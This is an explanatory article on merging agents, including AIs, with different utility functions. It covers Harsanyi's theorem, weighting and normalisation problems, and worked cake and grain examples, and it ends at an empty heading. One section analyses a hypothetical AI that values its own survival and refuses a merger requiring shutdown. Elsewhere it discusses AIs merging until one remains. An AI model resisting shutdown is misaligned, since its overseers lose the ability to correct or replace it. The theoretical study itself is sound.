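# Merging agents with different utility functions into one

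## What does it mean to merge two agents into one?

Merging two agents means replacing them with a single agent that acts for both. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or an AI system. The idea took its usual form when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* (July 2008) to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. Dai imagined two AIs that want different things and could both gain by cooperating. They build a third AI, the merged agent, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numbers for how much each AI wants each outcome), and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

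Dai started from the choice that two corporations face when they could profit from working together, which is whether to trade or combine. If they trade, they bear the cost of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Combining removes some of those costs but raises agency costs, which a company bears for as long as it exists because its managers and staff have their own interests and must be kept working on its business.

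Dai argued that two AIs might escape it because they decide what the new agent will pursue. Each only has to check once, during construction, that the new AI will try to maximise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If the argument holds, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until only one is left. But if the two AIs cannot tell from the construction what their successor will pursue, the agency costs come back, and by then neither AI has any resources left to object with. Dai returned to the theme in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which uses merging as its main example of how AIs could outdo humans at cooperation.

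The writer Scott Alexander later put the idea into a story, reproduced in the *value handshakes* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from Andromeda wants thumbtacks. Both know that Earth's AI has a 60% chance of winning a war. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face anyone else, so both rewrite themselves into an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

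Alexander claims that this beats a treaty that gives each AI half of the universe. To see how it could, suppose there are 100 tonnes each of two ores. A tonne of the first makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a tonne of the second makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each ore, one makes 150 + 50 = 200 paperclips and the other makes 200 thumbtacks. A merged agent can use all of the first ore for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, making 300 of each. The two AIs could get the same result by swapping ore, but they would have to negotiate the rate and monitor each other afterwards.

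Alexander's AIs modify themselves instead of building a new agent as Dai's do. Dai had also considered self-modification, as an option for minds that cannot merge. Each member of a group adopts the same combined utility function but remains a separate agent, and because they all want the same thing, they have nothing left to fight over. Dai expected this to work as well as a merger as long as someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. That condition limits how far the process can go, because once only two groups remain, there is no third party. Joint construction avoids the need for one by letting both agents watch the successor being built before they hand over their resources.

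### Utilities, lotteries and policies

In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Alice's utility function assigns 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one, and Bob's assigns the same numbers to his own share.

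A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If the robot tosses a fair coin for the whole cake, Alice's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. She would rather have half the cake for certain, which gives her 20. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

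The cake will be red or green, and nobody knows which until it arrives. The probabilities that an agent starts from, before it makes new observations, are its prior. Critch and Russell give Alice and Bob different priors, but suppose for now that both think the two colours equally likely. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation, so the robot's policy may depend on the colour that it sees:

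| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: cut in half | 25 | 10 |
| Always give all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 15 | 15 |

The last policy is wasteful, since cutting every cake in half would leave both agents better off. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The first three policies in the table are all Pareto-optimal. The pairs of expected utilities that Pareto-optimal policies reach form the Pareto frontier. Pareto optimality is a weak standard, since a policy that gives Alice everything meets it.

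A merged agent of Dai's kind would choose a point on that frontier by multiplying Alice's utility by one positive weight and Bob's by another, then picking the division with the highest sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions a shared goal must be a weighted sum of this kind. With weights of one half each, giving Alice the whole cake scores 15 and cutting it scores 20, so the merged agent cuts it. If the weights sum to 1, Alice gets the whole cake only when her weight exceeds two thirds.

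### Where the numbers come from

Alice may not know that half a cake is worth 20 to her. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure such numbers from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) covers the method in detail. We first set the two ends of the scale, say 0 for no cake and 30 for a whole one. Then we look for the lottery between no cake and a whole cake that Alice finds exactly as good as half a cake for certain. If that lottery gives her a two-thirds chance of the whole cake, then half a cake is worth two thirds of 30, or 20.

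Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that the method works for every agent whose preferences among lotteries obey four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, must not reverse the preference between them.

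If the agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any axiom has no such function.

People do violate these axioms, independence in particular. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. If 66 of the tickets are then made worthless in both options, the choice is between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Both options have changed in the same way, so the independence axiom forbids the switch. No utility function over the prizes fits these choices, so someone who makes them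 has no such function to merge with another agent's. The merged agent may also violate the axioms. In September 2008 Dai, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two agents who both satisfy them may be willing to merge only into one that does not.

The theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the unit of the scale. If a function u describes an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. If we multiply Alice's utilities by 4 and add 1, they become 1, 81 and 121. Half a cake scores 81 and the coin toss 61, so she still prefers the half, just as the warmer of two days stays warmer when we convert the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other changes alter her preferences, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. For example, if we lower only the value of half a cake, from 20 to 14, she prefers the coin toss at 15. The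 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which two sets of utilities rank the outcomes of a walk identically but lead to opposite advice about taking an umbrella.

The arbitrary unit doesn't affect what a single agent chooses, but it can affect how a merged agent divides the cake. Multiplying Alice's original numbers by ten, to get 0, 200 and 300, changes none of her own choices. But a merged agent that gives equal weight to her new numbers and Bob's old ones scores the whole cake for Alice at 150 and the two halves at 110, so it gives her the whole cake. A shift doesn't change the merged agent's choice, because it raises the score of every option by the same amount. Nothing in either person's choices shows that 10 units for Alice are worth 10 units for Bob.

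### Explicit utility functions and opaque policies

Building the sum requires obtaining the two utility functions, and the theorem does not guarantee that this is possible. It establishes that some function fits the agent's preferences, but several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that an agent can fit such a description without really having those utilities. The difference is easy to see in chess programs.

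A utility function is explicit if it is stored in a form that people or other programs can inspect, copy and recombine. For example, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed that a computer judge positions with a short formula, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces. Each side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn, with half a point off for each of several pawn weaknesses and a tenth of a point for each available move. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. The score is a stand-in for the real aim of winning, but anyone can read it and change it. A programmer could merge this program on equal terms with one that differs only in scoring a bishop at 3.5 by setting the bishop's value to 3.25.

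Leela Chess Zero is a family of neural networks that learn chess by playing against themselves. The network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. Leela's developers train the move probabilities to match the moves that a search procedure explored most, and the forecast to match how the games ended. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a related network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using the move probabilities alone. BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, using one pass through its 15 layers per move and without searching ahead.

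An opaque policy is a learned policy from which nobody can read an objective directly. BT4 is an example. No line in it sets a bishop at 3 points, and its move probabilities show which move it favours but don't provide a scale of outcomes that a programmer could multiply by a weight and add to another. People know that it plays to win because they know how its developers trained it. The forecast in the other Leela network is closer to a utility function, since it assigns a number to each position, but a second neural computation produces that number and there is no formula to edit.

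Opaque agents may have other ways to cooperate easily. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai noted that copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could run much larger parts of an economy than a company does now, even without an explicit utility function. This works because the copies are already on the same side, unlike two agents that need a merger.

### What a merger has to settle

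Alice and Bob would have to agree on several things before a robot could act for both of them, even if there were only three outcomes and the robot did what they told it.

- A common set of outcomes. Alice and Bob both assign numbers to divisions of the same cake. An AI that counts paperclips and one that scores chess positions would first need a description of the world to which both functions apply. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks for a little less in a formal model of two players building a machine: they must agree on what the machine can observe and do and on how many steps it runs for, but each may describe the states of the world in their own way.
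- Weights. The numbers in the sum decide who gets the cake, and the units behind them are arbitrary. Even Alexander's 60–40 mix could refer to shares of the output or to weights in a sum, which are different goals. Each agent will also compare the offer with its disagreement point, what it gets if no merger is agreed. In Critch's model that could mean two separate machines that compete with each other.
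- Beliefs. Alice may be sure that the cake is red while Bob is sure that it is green, and the robot has to act on some set of probabilities. Dai suggested, in a closing note to the 2008 message, combining the priors in the same way as the utility functions.
- Honesty. Critch assumes that the players already know each other's beliefs and know which policy the machine will follow. Outside the model, an agent may gain by misreporting what it wants, or by keeping back some of its assets at the handover.
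- Access to the objectives. With Shannon's program, access means reading one formula. With BT4, someone would have to work out what the network pursues from its moves, its training or its internal computations, or else find a way to combine two networks without knowing.

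## When can two utility functions be added together?

Harsanyi published his theorem in a 1955 article on welfare economics, where the merged agent is a society, or an impartial judge acting for it, and the original agents are its citizens. The mathematics also covers other groups. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) suggests alien species that agree to pursue common goals, a family that decides on behalf of its members and an AI that acts for several people, but warns that some cases may not fit the theorem easily.

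For Alice and Bob, there are four assumptions:

- Alice's and Bob's preferences among lotteries obey the four axioms, so each of them has a utility function.
- The merged agent's preferences obey the axioms too.
- All three judge the same lotteries. They agree on what the possible outcomes are and how probable each lottery makes them.
- The merged agent respects unanimity. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent.

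Let A, B and M be utility functions for Alice, Bob and the merged agent. If the assumptions hold, there are numbers a, b and c such that M = a × A + b × B + c for every outcome. The numbers a and b are the weights, and the constant c doesn't affect any choice.

These assumptions still allow a merged agent that Alice and Bob would hate. Hänni points out that an agent could maximise minus the sum of their utilities and pass the test, since it is indifferent whenever they both are. To rule it out, the merged agent has to respect a stronger form of unanimity:

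| What the merged agent must respect | What follows for the weights |
|---|---|
| If both are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent | They can be positive, zero or negative |
| If both find one lottery at least as good as another, so does the merged agent | Some pair of weights fits in which neither is negative |
| The previous rule and, if one of them also strictly prefers that lottery, so does the merged agent | Some pair of positive weights fits |

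Economists call the rule in the bottom row Strong Pareto. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) notes that Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the rule in the top row, though he suggested a stronger version in a footnote.

Even under Strong Pareto, different sets of weights may give the same merged utility function. Suppose a third agent, Carol, joins the merger, and her utility always equals Alice's plus Bob's. Adding up all three gives 2 × A + 2 × B. But 3 × A + 3 × B − C gives the same total, and Carol's weight there is negative. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a similar example. The weights are unique only if no agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Otherwise, an agent's weight may be a poor measure of its influence.

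Someone might prefer to combine the two functions in another way, for example by multiplying them, so that the merged agent avoids leaving either person with nothing. Suppose the robot can give Alice and Bob half a stale cake each, which both value at 10, or toss a coin for a whole fresh cake, which gives the winner a utility of 30 and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 15. But a merged agent that multiplies their utilities scores the stale halves at 10 × 10 = 100 and either result of the toss at 30 × 0 = 0, so it chooses the stale cake. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this point about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought further. If such an AI obeys the axioms but does not maximise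 a weighted sum, it may make a choice that is bad for everyone it serves.

### Why it has to be a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example about fruit. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. An apple has utility 0.6 for Alice, meaning she finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the merged agent's scale, the outcome where Alice and Bob get a banana each scores 1, and the outcome where they get a coconut each scores 0. What should an apple for Alice and a strawberry for Bob score?

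When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he is indifferent between the outcomes, so the merged agent has to share Alice's preferences. Alice is indifferent between the apple and her 60% chance of a banana, so if "banana for Alice, coconut for Bob" scores w, then "apple for Alice, coconut for Bob" scores 0.6 × w. Similarly, if "coconut for Alice, banana for Bob" scores v, then "coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob" scores 0.8 × v.

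We can find the merged agent's score for "apple and strawberry" by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Alice has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. They are both indifferent between the tosses, so the merged agent is too. Half the score of "apple and strawberry" must therefore equal half of 0.6 × w plus half of 0.8 × v. Doubling both sides gives a score of 0.6 × w + 0.8 × v, which is a weighted sum of Alice's utility and Bob's. Each person's weight is the merged agent's score for giving that person a banana and the other a coconut.

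This proof assumes that Alice can get any fruit regardless of which fruit Bob gets. That fails when they are dividing a single cake, since they cannot both have all of it. Hänni's proof doesn't need this assumption and works for any finite set of outcomes. It treats a utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the merged agent's list is not a combination of Alice's list, Bob's list and a constant, we can subtract the closest combination and look at what is left.

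For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes: nobody wins a prize, only Alice does, only Bob does, or both do. Alice's list is (0, 1, 0, 1) and Bob's is (0, 0, 1, 1). If the merged agent cares only about both of them winning, its list is (0, 0, 0, 1). The closest combination is half of Alice's list plus half of Bob's minus a quarter, and subtracting it from the merged agent's list leaves (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼). If we add this to a lottery that gives each outcome a probability of ¼, we get a lottery with a 50% chance that nobody wins and a 50% chance that both do. Alice and Bob each still have a 50% chance of a prize, so they are indifferent between the two lotteries. But the merged agent prefers the new one, because its expected utility has risen from ¼ to ½.

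The same thing happens with any other leftover. Its entries add up to zero, so adding a small enough multiple of it to an even lottery gives another lottery, and the change never affects Alice's or Bob's expected utility. Unanimity therefore requires the leftover to be zero. Anyone who wants the merged agent to care whether Alice and Bob win together must give up one of the assumptions.

### The geometric argument

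Critch and Russell derive the weighted sum differently, using what they call the Polytope Lemma. They require only that the merged agent's policy be Pareto-optimal, without assuming that the agent obeys the axioms. They also allow the agent to choose randomly between policies before it starts, as long as it then sticks to its choice.

Each policy corresponds to a point on a chart, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the robot chooses between two policies with a fair coin toss, the result is the point halfway between them, and other odds give the other points on the line segment joining them. The set of points the robot can reach is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. If the number of basic policies is finite, the set is a polygon.

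The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper right edge of this shape. Because the shape is convex, we can lay a ruler against any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of the ruler. The ruler's slope gives the weights for the two utilities. Every point along the ruler has the same weighted sum, and no point in the shape has a higher one.

On the cake chart, giving Alice the whole cake is the point (30, 0), cutting it is (20, 20) and giving Bob the whole cake is (0, 30). Moving from (20, 20) to (30, 0), Alice gains 10 and Bob loses 20, so when Alice's weight is two thirds and Bob's is one third, every policy on that edge ties for the highest weighted sum. This includes the policy of cutting only the green cakes, which reaches (25, 10). The weights alone do not determine which of these policies the robot picks. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the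 robot picks the corner (20, 20).

Critch and Russell also state the converse, that every policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. This is guaranteed only if both weights are positive, but their statement allows one to be zero. If Bob's weight is zero, the robot gets the same score whether it hands him a spare biscuit that Alice doesn't want or throws the biscuit away.

This assumes that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. If they had different priors, the chart would show each person's expected utility under their own prior, and the weight the robot gives each of them would shift as it learned more.

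### Splitting a tonne of grain

Suppose that the merged agent has one tonne of grain to divide. Alice gets x tonnes, which give her a utility of √x, and Bob gets the rest, which gives him √(1 − x). Each extra kilogram is worth less to a person who already has a lot. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the merged agent maximises

w × √x + (1 − w) × √(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little grain from one person to the other changes nothing. The gain to Alice per tonne moved is w / (2√x) and the loss to Bob is (1 − w) / (2√(1 − x)). Setting these equal and squaring gives

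x / (1 − x) = (w / (1 − w))².

| Alice's weight | Alice's share | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

If Alice's weight is two thirds and Bob's is one third, she gets twice his utility and four times his grain. Weights of 60 and 40 split the grain 69–31. If Alexander's two AIs had utilities like these and wanted to divide a resource 60–40, they would need weights of about 55 and 45.

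The squares of the two utilities always add up to 1, so the frontier here is a quarter of a circle. It has no flat edges, so each pair of weights picks out a single split. Bob gets some grain whenever his weight is positive, because the first few grams are worth so much to him. Giving Alice the whole tonne is Pareto-optimal, but the merged agent does it only if Bob's weight is zero.

If their utilities were x and 1 − x, the frontier would be a straight line. The merged agent would then give everything to whoever had the larger weight, and with equal weights it would be indifferent between splits.

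### What does the sum measure?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total welfare of everyone affected. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the numbers in the sum come from choices between lotteries, and that nobody had shown that they measure how well off a person is.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's welfare each rises in direct proportion to the grain they have. Each would rather have half a tonne for certain than toss a coin for a whole one, and their choices between lotteries give each of them the utility function √x, where x is their grain in tonnes. A merged agent with equal weights then prefers an even split to any other, even though total welfare is the same however the grain is divided. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that such an agent is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra importance to gains for people who are worse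 off. On their account, the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk.

Another economist, John Weymark, added that the sum depends on a convention. If we square Alice's utility, we get x, which ranks guaranteed amounts of grain in the same order. If we described both Alice and Bob with squared utilities, the merged agent would make the same choices, but its goal would be the square root of Alice's number plus the square root of Bob's, rather than a plain sum of their numbers. We use the original numbers because they let us calculate the value of a lottery by averaging.

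Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer both objections. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has never thought about risk, and ask how this person could extend the ranking to lotteries. If the extended ranking obeys the axioms and respects unanimity, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so it is a weighted sum of the utilities derived from people's preferences over lotteries. Riskless outcomes are then ranked both by total welfare and by a weighted sum of utilities. Given enough variety in what people want, that can happen only if each person's welfare and utility match, apart from the zero point and the unit. So a utilitarian who thinks that welfare is x, while people's choices give a utility of √x, must reject either the axioms or unanimity, and the objection holds only for someone who does. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may still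 be unequal, whereas traditional utilitarians wanted them to be equal.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. In her view, earlier utilitarians' notion of well-being did not settle when one improvement in a person's life was twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was entitled to settle it with lotteries. She treats comparisons between different people as a separate question and agrees that Harsanyi had not justified equal weights.

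This objection matters little to agents deciding whether to merge. Alice wants to know whether the merged agent's policy gives her more expected utility than her disagreement point, and she can work this out from the utilities derived from her preferences over lotteries. An AI that counts paperclips can make the same comparison even if it has no welfare. The objection matters more when someone has to justify the merger to others. For example, a government that built an AI to act for its citizens could not claim from the theorem alone that the AI maximised their total welfare.

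### Goals that use different models of the world

Even two explicit utility functions may not meet the theorem's conditions. A common obstacle is that they are not defined over the same set of outcomes.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studied this problem in a single agent, which replaces its model of the world with a better one and finds that its goal refers to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc looked for a translation between the two models that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible in both, so that the agent could score each new state by the old states that correspond to it.

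Two agents could use the same method. Suppose Alice's robot divides a corridor into a left half, worth 0, and a right half, worth 1, while Bob's robot divides it into three equal parts. The middle part overlaps both halves equally, so a natural translation of Alice's function gives it a score of ½. But Alice may have wanted the robot to stand by a door at the far right end, in which case the middle part should score 0. Her function doesn't settle which score is right, so choosing a translation means making a new decision about her goal, and Bob may prefer a different one.

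One way around this is to add the expected utilities of whole policies, as the Polytope Lemma does. Alice can then calculate a policy's value with her own model and Bob with his, as Critch allows. But the merged agent has to keep both models. It is also harder to check whether Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, because they can compare what they expect the agent to observe but not the hidden states behind those observations. If the merged agent discovers that one of the models is badly wrong, it faces de Blanc's problem again.

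### Goals that mention the agent itself

Some goals refer to the agent that has them. For example, two AIs might each want the number in their own memory register to be as high as possible. Their code may be identical, but they want different things. If they copy both utility functions into a successor and add them, both copies will refer to the successor's register. The merged agent would then raise a number that neither original AI cared about.

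The solution is to replace "my register" with a fixed description, such as "the register in machine 1", before adding the functions. The outcomes then include what happens to each machine, and the theorem applies as usual.

An AI that values its own survival is harder to merge. Suppose it assigns 100 utility to surviving and 1 to each paperclip, up to 50 paperclips. If the merger requires it to shut down, no successor can give it more than 50 utility, so it will refuse if it has more than a 50% chance of surviving without a merger. The utility functions can still be added, but no choice of weights makes up for the shutdown. The agents could agree to keep the original machine running under the successor's control. They could also modify themselves, as Alexander's AIs do, if this AI counts its modified version as itself.

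### Goals with absolute priorities

An agent has lexical priorities if it compares options by its most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. For example, an AI might always choose the option with the lowest chance of a fire, and consider how many paperclips each option produces only when the chances are equal.

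An agent that minimizes the chance of fire first, and only then cares about paperclips, violates the continuity axiom. Suppose there are three outcomes, from worst to best: a fire, no fire and no paperclips, and no fire and one paperclip. Continuity requires some lottery between the worst and the best to be exactly as good as the middle outcome. But any lottery with a chance of fire is worse than the middle outcome, and one with no chance of fire is better because it guarantees the paperclip. No utility function that gives each outcome a single number can therefore represent these preferences.

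An agent's utility can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. Suppose an AI's list has fire safety first and paperclips second, so it compares two options by paperclips only when they are equal on fire safety. If it merges with an AI that only wants thumbtacks, the merged agent's list could have a weighted sum of fire safety and thumbtacks first and paperclips second. This respects unanimity, but the merged agent will accept a small extra risk of fire for enough thumbtacks, and paperclips will matter only when the weighted sums are exactly equal. The first AI might still agree to merge if doing so lowered the overall chance of a fire, but it would probably give up its paperclips.

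If instead the merged agent put fire safety alone first, the thumbtack AI would lose out, because almost every action slightly changes the chance of a fire. A simpler fix is for the first AI to accept a very high exchange rate, such as a billion paperclips for one fire. This gives it an ordinary utility function but changes what it wants, so an AI with a true lexical priority has a reason to refuse.

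### Goals without an upper limit

An AI that values each paperclip equally, however many it already has, has an unbounded utility function. This causes trouble with lotteries that have infinitely many prizes. Suppose a lottery pays 2 paperclips with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, so the total is infinite. It stays infinite if we double every prize, so expected utility gives the AI no reason to prefer the better lottery. Fleurbaey and Mongin rely on a 1972 result by the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont, which implies that an agent's utility function must be bounded if its preferences cover every possible lottery and obey a strong form of continuity.

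The theorem still works if there are only finitely many outcomes, so two AIs can add their utility functions if they agree that the universe has room for a limited number of paperclips. But if that limit is very high, the sum can still be bad for the other party. Suppose Alice's AI gets 1 unit of utility per paperclip and has a weight of 0.01, while the utility of Bob's AI runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.99. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion paperclips adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the sum. Bob's AI can change the sum by at most 0.99, so the merged agent will pursue that remote chance even at the expense of everything Bob's AI values.

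They could avoid this by using a function that levels off, such as n / (n + 1,000,000) for n paperclips. Alice's AI would still want more paperclips, but it would be much less willing to gamble for them. As with the fire, it would be accepting a different goal in order to merge.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank every pair of options. Suppose Alice knows only that a book is worth between one and three apples to her. She prefers two books to one apple, because two books are worth at least two apples. But she cannot choose between two books and four apples, because the books could be worth anywhere from two to six apples. We can describe her with a set of utility functions, one for each possible value of a book in apples, and say that she finds one option at least as good as another only if every function in the set assigns it at least as much utility.

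*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to agents of this kind. The merged agent also has a set of utility functions. If it considers one option at least as good as another whenever Alice and Bob both do, then each of its functions is a weighted sum of one function from Alice's set and one from Bob's, with weights that are zero or positive. The result needs a technical condition on the sets. Without it, some of the merged agent's functions may only be limits of such sums.

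So a repair exists, but it leaves more to decide. The merged agent can have complete preferences even if Alice and Bob don't. For example, it could value a book at 1.5 apples and choose the four apples without overruling any of Alice's preferences. It could also be less decisive than they are, and in the extreme case act only when both agree. Alice and Bob have to agree on weights and on which of their possible utility functions to use, and Danan and colleagues show that they cannot always make these two decisions separately. The same mathematics covers an agent whose preferences are complete but only partly known to other people.

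John Wentworth argued in the LessWrong post *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee. Each member has an ordinary utility function and a veto, so the committee makes a change only if no member objects. It can turn down many trades, but nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves every member worse off.

In their 2023 reply to this argument, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell pointed out that the members of such a committee can often do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose two kinds of offer are equally likely. One gives Alice 3 units and takes 1 from Bob, and the other gives Bob 3 units and takes 1 from Alice. With vetoes, the committee rejects both and gains nothing. If Alice and Bob sign a contract to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit.

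A contract that covers every possible offer is a policy, so the geometric argument applies to it. If the contract is Pareto-optimal, the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum, and its preferences are complete in practice. But Alice and Bob have to sign before they know which offer will come, because afterwards one of them would rather keep the veto. They also need a way to enforce the contract. A merger would provide one, since the original agents would no longer be there to object. The two offers do little to determine the weights, because the committee would accept both with any weight for Alice between one quarter and three quarters.

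## How much weight should each agent's utility get?

As with cake, equal weights for dividing grain have no definite meaning until Alice and Bob fix the units of their utilities. Suppose Alice gets a share x of a tonne of grain, Bob gets the rest, and their utilities are √x and √(1 − x). Equal weights then split the grain in half. If Alice writes her utility as 10√x instead, which changes none of her own choices, x / (1 − x) rises from 1 to 100, and the merged agent gives her about 99% of the grain. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, because it allows any positive ones.

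Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. The AI researcher Abram Demski describes the main ways around it in *Comparing Utilities* (2020). Alice and Bob can normalise their utilities, which means putting them on a common scale, and then add them. Or they can bargain, and compare what each would gain over the disagreement point.

The methods give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose Alice values every kilogram equally, so her utility is x, while Bob's is still √(1 − x). If they fail to agree, neither gets any grain.

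### Putting utilities on a common scale

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Alice's and Bob's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the merged agent maximises x + √(1 − x). Alice's utility rises at a rate of 1 per extra tonne she gets, and Bob's at a rate of 1 / (2√(1 − x)) per extra tonne he gets. The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when Bob gets 0.25 tonnes and Alice gets 0.75 tonnes.

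Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to merging agents. Amartya Sen had objected that range normalisation is no fairer than other symmetrical rules, such as setting the worst option at 0 and the total of all the options at 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules do better than others at giving each party an equal say.

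Range normalisation does badly on this test. Suppose there are 100 options. Alice rates half of them 0 and half of them 1. Bob rates one option 0, one option 1 and the other 98 close to ½. Their ratings have the same range, but for most pairs of options Bob's ratings barely differ, while Alice's often differ by 1, so she wins nearly every dispute.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation. In the example with 100 options, this makes Bob's weight about seven times Alice's.

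The standard deviation depends on how likely each option is. If every split of the grain is equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.289 for Alice's utilities and 0.236 for Bob's. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation gives Bob the larger weight, and Alice gets 0.625 of a tonne. But if they calculate the standard deviations from only three equally likely splits, in which Alice gets all, half or none of the grain, she gets 0.76. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's prior over options. Alice and Bob may have different priors, so they would have to agree on one first.

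The same kind of choice comes up in practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes how to average the weights that different people give to the features of an outcome. It first scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, but notes that the weights themselves could add up to 1 instead. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two features and another cares equally about both. In the average, the first feature gets 2.4 times the weight of the second if the squares add up to 1, and 3 times if the weights themselves do.

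A normalised scale can also depend on a preference that never matters in practice. Suppose Alice assigns 100 utility to the number of stars in the Milky Way being odd, which neither she nor the merged agent can change. Her utilities now run from 0 to 101. After range normalisation, a tonne of grain for Alice adds only about 0.01 to the sum, so the merged agent gives all the grain to Bob.

One solution, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to normalise the expected utilities of the policies that the agent could actually follow. The stars then make no difference, because they add the same amount to the value of every policy. However, if the agent renormalised for each decision, a choice between two biscuits would carry as much weight for Alice as a choice that could ruin her. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show that such an agent can go in circles, choosing A over B, B over C and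 C over A. A merged agent can avoid both problems by setting the scale once, using whole policies, before it starts work.

### Bargaining over the gains

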